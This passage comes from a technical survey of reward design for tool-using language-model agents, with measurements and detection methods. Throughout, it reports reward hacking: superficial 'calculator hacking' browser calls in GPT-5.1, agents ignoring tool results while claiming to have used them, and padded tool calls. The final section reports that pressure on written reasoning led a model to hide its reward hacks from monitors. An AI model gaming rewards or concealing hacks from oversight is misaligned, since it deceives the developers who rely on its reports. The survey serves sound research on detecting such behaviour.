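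Task scores can also hide that computing cost. *E³-Orch* (2026) trained orchestrators with three rewards, including one for keeping costs low. Removing the cost reward reduced performance less than any other change tested, but it raised token costs by 24–82%. Normalising the sum of the three rewards, instead of each reward separately, lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.0 points. PARL also adds its terms together, but it is unknown whether normalising them separately would help.

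### What the published results can show

Moonshot compared Agent Swarm with Kimi K2.5 working as a single agent. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web, Agent Swarm scored an item-level F1 of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of required items that the system found. Agent Swarm also reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster, with the largest speedup at the highest target, an F1 of 70%.

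These figures compare whole systems and don't isolate the effects of the two bonuses, the annealing or the limit on critical steps, because Moonshot reports no runs without them. Agent Swarm can also do more work in total, since the orchestrator and each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps in the WideSearch tests.

Part of the benefit probably comes from giving each sub-agent a fresh context. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions, the single agent scored 60.6% and Agent Swarm 78.4%. But the single agent reached 74.9% when it was allowed to discard its history to free up space, which cuts Agent Swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5.

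Zhang judges that the public material on PARL doesn't give enough detail about the optimiser, data and ablations for others to reproduce it. Moonshot's launch post for its next major model, Kimi K3 (2026), mentions an analysis that used more than 20 sub-agents at once, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to delegate.

Moonshot's training curves suggest that the orchestrator keeps delegating after the bonuses are gone, because accuracy and the average number of parallel sub-agents rise together. But the curves don't mark when the bonus weights reached zero, and there is no comparison run in which the bonuses stayed.

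Tests of the released model give some indirect evidence. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with only a moderate number, and Kimi K2.5 came ninth in average accuracy. Its heavy use of sub-agents could be left over from a reward for creating them, but Qwen3.5-397B also ran unusually many. The test also provides little evidence about serial collapse, because its rules required the orchestrator to delegate and barred it from using tools or answering by itself.

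### Learning to delegate without a bonus

A bonus for delegating isn't always necessary. Gandhi and colleagues set the bonus's weight to zero in their main crafting experiments because the untrained model already delegated sometimes and solved a few tasks that way. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with sub-agents and another without them.

| Task | Without sub-agents | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
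| Crafting, small context | 24% | 95% |
| Crafting, large context | 73% | 96% |
| Research questions | 24% | 40% |

Delegation helped most when a single agent ran out of context, as in the BrowseComp results. The research result is less certain because the test had only 50 questions. These runs used no delegation bonus but did reward sub-agents for their own subtasks, so they don't show that rewarding only the final outcome would be enough to teach delegation.

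For transcripts too long to fit in the model's training context, the researchers used the bonus with a weight of 0.4. Between about steps 40 and 80, the orchestrator still started printing the whole transcript into its own context, which filled it up. It then went back to giving sections to sub-agents. This looks like a brief serial collapse that the bonus failed to prevent. The bonus may have helped the model recover, but there was no run without it for comparison.

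Working alone can also be the right choice. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represented each rollout as a graph of the dependencies between its steps. Sub-agents tended to help when few links connected separate parts of the work, while a single agent often did better when the steps were tightly connected. Delegating can also be much slower. On research questions that both of Gandhi and colleagues' models solved, the one with sub-agents took 233 seconds on average and the other took 13. The steps mostly had to happen in order, so only 1.6% of the delegated subtasks ran in parallel. A low rate of delegation is therefore evidence of serial collapse only on tasks where delegation would help.

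### Rewards for using stored skills

Some agents write small programs, called skills, while they solve a task and store them in a library to reuse in later tasks. As with sub-agents, a model may ignore the library, and developers sometimes add a reward for using it.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of similar tasks, with a method they call SAGE. Let $r^1$ and $r^2$ be the outcome rewards for the two tasks, each between 0 and 1, and let $u$ be 1 if the model uses a skill from the first task in the second. The rewards are

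$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbb{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbb{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u, \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbb{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u$$

If the model solves both tasks, it earns 1 for each, or 2 for each if it also reuses a skill. It earns no bonus for reusing a skill if the second task fails, which discourages careless reuse. But as with the conditional bonus for zooming, a pointless call still earns the bonus if the answer is right, and here the bonus doubles the reward.

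SAGE completed all three tasks in 60.7% of test scenarios, versus 51.8% for GRPO without a skill library, and generated less than half as many tokens. The library, the paired tasks and the bonus changed together, so this is another comparison of whole systems.

*SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for creating a new tool in the required format and for each tool call that runs successfully. Neither reward requires the tool to be useful, so an agent could collect both with trivial tools. The method may limit this by comparing the rewards that follow different uses of the same tool and by adding only the tools from the highest-scoring rollouts to the library.

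Tests that remove or add such rewards have had mixed results. In *Skill1* (2026), an agent with a skill library succeeded on 97.5% of tasks when trained with two auxiliary objectives and 90.2% when trained without them. Removing only one lowered the success rate by 3.5 or 2.6 percentage points, depending on which was removed. Because the objectives were left out from the start of training, these comparisons measure whether they help the agent learn, not whether the agent would keep using skills if the objectives were removed later.

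*Skill-V* (2026) found a small effect in the other direction, with a reward for intermediate steps lowering the success rate from 95.3% to 93.8%, though the difference could be due to chance. The system already validates and revises its skills outside the reward, so the extra reward may have had little left to improve.

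## Tool calls made for the reward and not for the answer

Bonuses for delegating or reusing skills can keep a behaviour going without making it useful. Something similar happened in a released product, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which kept calling its web browser but sometimes used it as a calculator.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

In these cases the model used the browser to do a calculation and behaved as though it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a new form of reward hacking. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) says that the model had learned to invoke search superficially. This wording suggests that training rewarded the model for making a web call, whether or not the call looked anything up. A calculation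 would be an easy way to earn such a reward, much like the one safe command that the knowledge-graph agent settled on under its stepwise reward.

OpenAI wasn't tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later tested whether deployment simulation would have caught it in time. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.1 write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and it found calculator hacking. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. It was also fairly common, so the result is limited evidence that an audit would catch rarer problems.

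OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the comparison. Its rate was therefore probably above 322 per 100,000 replies, the rate at which GPT-5.4 presented information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it wasn't. Calculator hacking continued at lower rates in later models, with 11.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 (about one in 2,800) for GPT-5.4. These rates are shares of all replies, including the many that don't use the browser, so the behaviour must be more frequent among replies that do.

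From the simulation, Williams and colleagues had predicted a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 21 times as high, the largest error among the 20 behaviours they forecast. They attribute most of it to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A developer who tests a model in an imperfect copy of its tool environment can therefore badly underestimate how often the model will misuse a tool.

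People outside OpenAI could also have found calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the behaviour appeared about as often as in real use. Users wrote those prompts well before GPT-5.1 existed, so the behaviour doesn't depend on anything new in how people use ChatGPT.

### A reward for making every required call

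It is easier to see how such calls arise in experiments with published reward formulas. The chemistry agent in *One Policy Is Enough*, mentioned earlier for its surplus calls, was rewarded only for recall. A reference call counted if it appeared anywhere in the rollout with the right arguments. Each question needed two to six calls, and later calls often used a value that an earlier one had returned.

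The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on this reward for 100 steps, without a warm start. The trained model chose 98% of the required tools, but about half of its roughly 18 calls per question repeated a tool it had already used, and it rarely reached an answer.

The reward neither penalized surplus calls nor scored the answer. One more call could raise recall but never lower it, and stopping to answer earned nothing. The optimum itself was therefore wrong, because calling every tool was the best policy under the reward as written.

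The repair was to reward the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a question needs three calls and the model makes 18 calls that include those three, its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. Making only the three needed calls would give an F1 of 1. The researchers tested three rewards of this kind, and each removed nearly all the surplus calls.

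The version of the reward they adopted still scores the tool calls and not the answer, so it does not penalize a drop in correct answers. After a warm start, further training with this reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 for choosing tools from 94.8 to 95.9, but its share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. Qwen2.5-7B improved on both measures, and its share of correct answers rose from 65.5% to 68.5%. The test had only 200 questions, so the changes in correct answers amount to 11 and 6 questions, and chance may explain part of them.

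Adding the answer to the reward didn't help either, because of how the researchers checked it. One version gave half the reward for repeating the exact values that the tools should return in the final answer. Only 57% of numeric values matched exactly, while 92% were within 1%, so the check was probably penalising ordinary rounding. Training with this version was the least stable of the three.

### Looking for the right evidence and ignoring it

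A developer can also reward the model for making calls with a sensible purpose. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that could crop an image, search by image and search by text. For each training question, a stronger model listed the evidence that the answer required. Each item included a goal (such as finding a game's release date), a suitable tool, and the information to take from the result.

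During training, a judge model reads the reasoning before each call to see whether it aims at one of the goals. It also reads the reasoning after the call to see whether the model has picked up the information. For a list of $N$ items, the reward is

$$R_{\text{NTEP}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D\right)$$

Here $H_{\text{info}}$ is the number of items the model picked up, $H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number of goals it aimed at, $M$ is the number of calls that fit no goal, and $D$ is the number of repeated calls for the same goal. Long and colleagues add half of this to the rewards for a right answer and a valid format.

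They also trained a variant without the information term and the penalty for repeats. Its reward for tool calls measured what the model was looking for, but not whether the model used what it found. After about step 100, the answer reward collapsed, while the reward for tool calls climbed to about 1.6. That reward could hardly have exceeded 1 if each goal had earned credit only once, so repeated calls were probably earning credit again.

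The final model made 5.36 calls per question, including 3.2 image searches. It averaged 34.6% accuracy on four search benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for the model trained with the full reward. Both models scored 83.4% on benchmarks that test fine visual detail. Long and colleagues tested the variant after it had collapsed, so an earlier checkpoint would have compared better.

One test question asked when a game was coming to the Nintendo Switch. The variant got the date from its first search but searched for it eight more times before answering correctly. The model trained with the full reward searched once. An answer reward gives both rollouts the same score. Under the formula above, the eight repeats reduce the reward by at least 0.8 from the 1 point that the single search earns.

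Retrying a failed search for the right thing can be worthwhile despite the penalty for repeats. The retry reduces the reward by 0.1 and adds 0.7 if it works, so it increases the expected reward when its chance of success is better than one in seven.

A model rewarded only for answers and format had nearly the same overall accuracy as one trained with the full reward (69.6% against 69.7%) but made twice as many tool calls (3.11 against 1.55). The comparison is rough because the first model trained on half as many questions. The main benefit of the full reward seems to be fewer calls, but it requires a list of evidence for every training question and a judge model throughout training.

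### Search agents that don't depend on their results

Developers of research agents that search the web often use a reward with two parts:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

The first part measures whether the output, including its tool calls, is well formed, and the second measures whether the final answer is right. The formula doesn't connect the two. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for an agent that scores well on both parts while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. By this definition, the zoom model that earned its bonus with failed calls and then answered from text was also tool-call hacking.

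Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools than its original two. After retraining, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which opens the pages a search finds. It did worse than the two-tool version on five of seven question sets, as scored by a judge model. Ma and colleagues treat the concentration on one tool as a sign of reward hacking. The concentration alone is weak evidence, because an agent might reasonably stick to search if the short extracts in the results already contain the answer.

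In a second, more direct test, Ma and colleagues kept the structure of a tool's response but replaced its text with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next check. The researchers present this as a typical example but don't give a rate, so it is hard to judge how often the agent ignores what its tools return.

Their remedy requires the agent to state after each call whether the result helped and, if so, to cite the passages it relied on. The reward averages three terms, including one for citations and one for the answer. The citation term is +1 when the statement is consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise. The answer term first measures whether the cited passages support the answer, then shifts towards measuring whether the answer is right as the agent's accuracy improves.

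The remaining term tests whether the agent's judgement depends on the evidence. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to calling a result helpful. The software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures the probability again. If it falls to 0.2, the agent earns the difference, 0.7, but it earns nothing if the probability doesn't change. When the agent has called a result unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the probability.

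This term measures how the agent judges its results, not how it reaches its answer. An agent could judge every passage correctly and then answer from memory, so the reward also needs the check that the cited passages support the answer. Without that check, training was unstable and often collapsed. The inserted passages only have to look relevant and may be false, so the term could also teach an agent to trust plausible text.

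Proof-of-Use reached 78.0% on 2Wiki and 67.2% on HotpotQA, compared with 67.4% and 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. It also had a warm start on examples written by GPT-5, but the warm start alone gave only 41.9% and 45.5%. When the researchers added a useless tool to a biomedical test, Proof-of-Use lost 1.7 points and the original DeepResearcher lost 7.1. This smaller drop is probably better evidence than the 2Wiki and HotpotQA scores that the training changed how the agent chooses its tools.

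### Calls triggered by a cue in the prompt

In another kind of failure, the model uses a tool competently on tasks that need it but also calls it for an irrelevant reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

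In each run, every factual question included a cue, such as the tag "[REFERENCE]" or a made-up web index number. The cue itself did not indicate whether a search was necessary, but during training it appeared only where searching was useful. The trained model then received mathematics problems with and without the cue.

With the web index cue, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder problems from DeepMath. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.4% to 83.0% on GSM8K and from 54.0% to 53.4% on DeepMath. The model could search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a reward for right answers did little to discourage searching. A different cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, although it raised the search rate by less than 10 points.

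Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, attaching code-like cues to the mathematics problems. This had little effect and did not produce a comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. They point out that accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed flat. The model may have to learn that a tool is useful before it can link a cue to that tool.

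The meaning of the cue also mattered. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. The model seems to link a cue to a tool most easily when the cue already suggests that tool.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the cue accompanied factual questions. The table shows how many percentage points the search rate rose when the cue was the instruction about answer tags.

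| Cued training questions suited to search | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and largely gone at 70%. Rises of one or two points are probably noise, because models trained without any cue showed similar rises. The threshold is based on a single cue and one run of 30 training steps at each level, so it may well differ in other settings. The result suggests that developers can reduce the risk by mixing the formats of the training data, so that no tag or instruction appears almost exclusively with one tool.

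To fix this, the researchers applied a penalty of 0.5 for each call that a judge model labeled unnecessary. The penalty removed nearly all of the cue's effect, and accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved. Those problems never needed a search, though, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

The penalty is also large, since two calls judged unnecessary cancel the reward for a right answer. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer the question without the tool. A small model may need the tool for questions that a competent one can answer alone, and the penalty would then discourage calls that the small model should make.

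### Calls to tools that don't exist

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning improved models' reasoning, the models more often made up tool calls when they had no tool or only unsuitable ones. This happened even when the training tasks were mathematics problems without tools. A reward for solving such problems measures the answer, not whether the model can recognise that no available tool fits a request.

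Qian and colleagues' bonus for longer reasoning had a similar effect on their smallest model, which lost almost all of its ability to recognise unsuitable tools. In both cases, the training tasks didn't cover the situation where the harm appeared, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have missed it.

### When the tool replaces the model's own skill

A model can also learn to use its tool well and lose the ability to work without it. A small student project found this in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. After training with a calculator, the model's accuracy without it fell to 0.036, or fewer than 4 puzzles in 100. The reward measured only whether the model solved the puzzle with the calculator available.

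The proposed remedy was annealed tool access, where the tool is gradually withdrawn during training. The model can practise with the calculator at first, but increasingly has to earn its reward without it. Annealing a bonus, by contrast, removes only the extra reward for using the tool and leaves the tool available.

A tool doesn't always displace the model's own skill. On MAT-Search, a set of image questions, Long and colleagues' trained model answered 84.7% correctly with tools and 61.3% without them. The score without tools was nearly the same as the original model's 62.0% before training. Kim and colleagues' vision model also kept much of what it had learned after it had almost stopped zooming. Skill at Countdown may be more vulnerable because the calculator does a step that the model would otherwise have to practise, whereas a search supplies facts that the model never had.

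Annealed access suits a tool meant as a training aid. If the task needs the tool, as with current facts or text too small to read, withdrawing it would leave the model with only its guesses to learn from.

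## How to detect that a reward is suppressing a tool

To establish that a reward is suppressing a tool, a developer has to show that the model has lost some useful tool use and that the reward caused the loss. Training logs help with the first part, and they are easy to keep because every training step already produces the rollouts they draw on.

### Reading the training logs

Most developers look first at the call rate, which is the share of rollouts with a tool call or the average number of calls. The call rate shows when a model stops using a tool entirely, as Su and colleagues' vision model did, but it can stay level while skill declines, as in the mathematics run with negative tool credit. It can also rise without the model using the results, as it did when a curiosity bonus rewarded failed zoom calls. A fall may be a good sign, since Fang and Sun's model almost stopped using Python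 on school-level problems and became more accurate.

The success rate of tool calls would have revealed the decline in the mathematics run. However, a model can raise this rate by making only easy calls, and a successful call may contribute nothing to the answer. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) checked for this by sorting every test rollout by how it ended. The number of questions on which the model's lookups found nothing relevant fell from 1,435 at an early checkpoint under the command-variety reward to 824 at the peak under the retrieval reward. Over the same interval, the number on which the model found something relevant but still answered wrongly rose from 731 to 1,108, so much of the improvement in its lookups did not lead to correct answers.

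Plotting each reward component separately can show that the total is rising for the wrong reason. Under the retrieval reward, the total peaked after accuracy had fallen to zero. The answer had only a quarter of the weight, so losing all accuracy removed about 0.10 points, and gains in the other components more than offset the loss. With GRPO, plotting how much each component varies within a group also helps, because a component with the same value in every rollout in the group has no effect on the advantages, however large its average.

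Component plots can't show a problem that no component measures. Under the stepwise reward, the plots would have looked normal because the formula didn't depend on what the model did with a result. OpenAI likewise found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 through an open-ended audit rather than a metric it was already tracking.

Tool credit, the sum of the advantages on tool-call tokens, indicates whether an update as a whole favours the model's calls. A negative value isn't alarming by itself, since tool credit was negative in most early batches of the mathematics run while accuracy was still rising. A value near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the model has stopped calling its tool and there are no tool-call tokens to sum over.

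### Tool lift as a paired test

None of these measures establishes that the tool helps. Tool lift does so more directly, provided that the model answers the same questions with the tool and without it. If $b$ questions are right only with the tool and $c$ are right only without it, out of $n$ questions, then

$$\text{lift} = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

Questions with the same result both times don't affect the difference. McNemar's test, which Sun and Kazakov use for paired comparisons, therefore looks only at the questions where the results disagree:

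$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the tool made no difference.

Sun and Kazakov measured lift on 500 questions, counting a question as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. The lift was −0.4 points under the stepwise reward, meaning the model solved two fewer questions with the tool than without it. Under the command-variety reward, the lift was +14.2 points at step 100 and +11.4 points in the later run with a stronger KL penalty. Ordinary accuracy would not have distinguished the stepwise model from the step-100 model, which scored 32.5% and 32.2% respectively.

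To illustrate how sure one can be of these readings, suppose the results with and without the tool disagree on about 100 of the 500 questions. A lift of 11.4 points then means that roughly 79 questions are right only with the tool and 22 only without it. The test gives a value of 31, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For the stepwise model, the counts would be 49 and 51, and the test value would be 0.01.

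That second result doesn't prove that the lift is zero. At this level of disagreement, 500 questions give a margin of error of about 3.9 points either way, so a true lift of 3 points would fit the data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lift of size $\delta$ when a share $d$ of the questions disagree, a developer needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{\delta^2}$$

questions. With $d = 0.2$, that is about 110 questions for a lift of 12 points, 630 for 5 points, 3,900 for 2 points and 15,700 for 1 point. Using a different set of questions for each condition would be more expensive. At an accuracy of 40%, each set would have to be about 2.4 times as large. Extra attempts per question reduce the noise from sampling, but they don't make up for having too few questions.

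A large lift can also mislead, because lift grows when the model gets worse without the tool. The step-100 model was no more accurate than the stepwise model, so its higher lift probably came at least partly from weaker answers without the tool. The Countdown model that could hardly solve a puzzle without its calculator is a more extreme case. Developers should therefore report both accuracies and the difference between them. Helm and Gurevych's experiments showed that measuring how much the tool added to what training could achieve requires comparison with a separate model trained without the tool.

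### Accuracy on tasks that need the tool

A low lift may just mean that the test questions don't need the tool. Testing on questions that do would avoid this problem, but they are hard to identify. Sun and Kazakov separated out 2,556 questions that the original model had failed in all ten attempts. The stepwise model answered 18.3% of them correctly, almost always without using anything the tool returned, so ten failures evidently didn't prove that a question needed a lookup. Some of the original model's answers may have been correct but not in the exact form the checker required.

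The self-distilled model answered 26.9% of the same questions correctly, but only 4.2% through the tool. The tool's visible contribution was larger, at 10.1%, on the 975 easier questions, where the model needed it less.

A better test set would contain questions that the model fails without the tool but can answer when given the right tool result. Zheng and colleagues filtered their zoom training data in a similar way. A fall in accuracy on this set is good evidence that the model has lost useful tool skill, though the set can miss a decline on questions where the tool helps only sometimes.

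### Attributing the decline to shaping

After confirming a decline, the developer can look for its cause by comparing training runs that differ only in the reward, with the same starting model, seeds and data. One run keeps the full reward, another removes the suspected term, and a third uses the outcome reward alone.

| Full reward | Suspected term removed | Outcome reward alone | Likely cause |
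|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Holds | Holds | The suspected term |
| Declines | Declines | Holds | Another added term |
| Declines | Declines | Declines | The outcome reward or the training setup |
| Declines | Holds | Declines | The suspected term cancels out the help from other terms |

Even if tool use declines in all three runs, the suspected term may have sped up the decline. This happened in the first section's worked example of the training trap, where the penalty for failed calls tripled the initial push away from a tool that was already at a disadvantage.

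Varying the reward term's weight can strengthen the evidence that the term suppresses the tool, for example if tool use declines sooner at higher weights. Under GRPO, however, the term could still be responsible without such a trend, because its weight cancels out in groups whose rollouts otherwise earn the same reward. The most important comparison is between a weight of zero and any other weight.

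Runs with different rewards diverge even when they share a seed, because the models produce different rollouts as soon as their updates differ, so each reward needs several seeds. If tool use collapses in all four runs with the term and in none of the four without it, chance would produce a split that clean, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. With three runs of each kind, it would be 10%.

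Sun and Kazakov came close to this standard when they added a two-call condition to the retrieval reward. Tool use collapsed in all four seeds without the condition and in none of the three seeds with it.

Their results also show how often to save checkpoints. The model went from its best result to zero between steps 250 and 300. If they had saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, they would have seen only the collapsed model and might have concluded that the reward never worked. With one every 100 steps, they would have missed the peak, since the share of questions answered correctly through the tool was 8.2% at step 200 and zero at step 300. Even their 50-step spacing is too coarse to show what failed first during the collapse. Saving the rollouts and reward components from every step would help, and takes much less storage than extra checkpoints of a large model.

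Restarting training from a checkpoint shortly before the decline, with the suspected term removed, takes less compute than a full run without the term. If the model still collapses, the term may have damaged it before the checkpoint, so this experiment can't replace the full run.

### Warning signs before a collapse

Some signals change before performance drops. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple games and a simulated online shop. In several of the games, performance improved and then collapsed. The models' reasoning was varied early in training but became repetitive, a failure the researchers call the "Echo Trap".

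The earliest sign was often a fall in the standard deviation of the reward, which measures how much rollouts for the same task differ in success. In a PPO run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, both fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. The standard deviation can also fall because most rollouts succeed and earn similar rewards, and the Frozen Lake policy was close to optimal at step 40.

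For a shaped reward, the developer should calculate this standard deviation from the outcome reward alone. Rollouts that all fail can still receive different tool-call penalties, which would keep the variation in the total reward high after the answers stopped providing any signal.

Entropy fell steadily in healthy runs. Sudden rises or erratic changes tended to accompany a collapse. Spikes in the size of the gradient came later, at step 90 in Frozen Lake, 110 in Sokoban and 170 in a simple gambling game. The model was unlikely to recover after such a spike, so spikes are more useful for deciding when to stop a run than for preventing a collapse.

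Entropy can also look healthy when the model has stopped responding to the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe models whose reasoning still varied between attempts at one task but would have fitted any other task just as well. They call this template collapse. The reason entropy misses it follows from a standard identity:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The usual entropy measures track $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety of reasoning $Z$ for a given input $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, can fall to zero without lowering that variety.

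To estimate how much the reasoning depended on the prompt, the researchers took the reasoning from a batch of rollouts and calculated how probable each piece would be after every prompt in the batch. They then counted how often the prompt that had actually produced the reasoning gave it the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a model whose reasoning ignored the prompt would score about 1.6%. In their training runs, this kind of measure fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the best version had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures, but that is still too weak to rely on alone.

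Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to low reward variance. When the rollouts for a prompt earn similar rewards, the task reward provides little training signal, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still apply with the same strength to every prompt. To test this directly, they divided prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. Success and dependence on the input both fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

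A developer could adapt this calculation to detect superficial tool use by replacing a tool call's result with the result from another question. If the model assigns the same probability to the text after the call, it is probably not using the tool's results.

### Examining a reward before the full training run

Researchers can also measure what a reward encourages before training on it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) does this for Overcooked, a game in which two simulated cooks prepare soup together. The cooks are small neural networks, not language models. In one kitchen, only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, but the game's built-in shaping gives 5 for picking up any cooked soup.

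Their test replays a recorded moment of the game twice, once with one cook acting and once with both cooks standing still. The incentive to act is the difference in that cook's reward:

$$d = r(\text{act}) - r(\text{stay})$$

The value should be positive for a useful action and negative for a harmful one, but it was +5 for picking up a worthless soup. In 150 test episodes, cooks trained on this reward delivered 407 soups, all of them worthless, and 386 of those contained a single onion.

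A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used the measurements to revise the reward. Its first revision corrected this incentive by penalising starting an invalid soup or picking one up, but the cooks then earned nothing. They began to deliver valid soups only after another revision gave both cooks credit for putting useful ingredients in the pot.

In this kitchen, one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, so it matters who gets the credit. When Urgun and Gungor gave all the credit for placing an ingredient to the cook who put it in the pot, without changing the team's total reward for placing it, the average return fell from about 68 to 0.4. A plot of the total reward for each event could not have revealed this problem. The problem arises only when each agent learns from its own reward, which could happen if a developer trained sub-agents together with their orchestrator.

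Training with the final reward produced an average return of 87.2, compared with 37.3 for a reward that the same language model designed without the measurements. In a second kitchen, the difference was much smaller (380.4 compared with 372.1). Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so the benefit of the measurements is uncertain, although the test clearly identified the faulty bonus.

For a tool-using model, a similar check would compare the scores of a few prepared rollouts under the proposed reward, such as a useful call, a pointless call before a correct answer, and a correct guess without a call. If the pointless call scores highest, the reward has the wrong optimum. To look for a training trap, the developer would need the starting model's own rollouts on the same questions, some with the tool required and some with it forbidden. If the rollouts with the tool earn less on average,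 training will initially discourage calls, even if skilled tool use would earn the most.

#### Short trial runs

Some problems appear only once a policy starts learning. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rewards for small grid games and tested each reward in a 500-episode trial run. They used simple rules to check for signs of trouble, and the language model revised the reward up to three times before full training.

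One rule flags a reward if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. It is meant for cases like one where a reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect it and solved the task only about 5% of the time. Another rule flags shaping as possibly too weak when both the reward and the success rate are below 0.1.

On DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with this procedure. A reward that the language model wrote in one attempt reached 58.3%. But the diagnosis itself may explain only a small part of the improvement:

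| Information given for revisions | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a fixed list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and the diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

With ten seeds per condition, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance on both tasks. A fixed list of common mistakes gave much of the benefit without any detection.

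The rules can also raise false alarms, because a low success rate is normal early in training. In a smaller test with three seeds, turning off the rule for high reward and low success raised the result on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. That rule's threshold would have missed Sun and Kazakov's stepwise model, which ignored its tool but answered 32.5% of questions correctly. A short trial would also have missed the collapse under the retrieval reward, which came after 250 steps of improvement.

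### Written reasoning as evidence

The model's written reasoning can help explain a decline in tool use. For example, it may include statements that a call would be a waste or that one quick search will satisfy the grader. But the reasoning becomes weaker evidence if training penalises such statements, because the model can avoid the penalty by leaving them out.

Google gave an example of this in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

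Features associated with reward hacking also became 26% more common in the solutions. If the number of hacks rose by the same amount, a monitor that counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have recorded a fall of about 10%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. The run with the pressure was small and not part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

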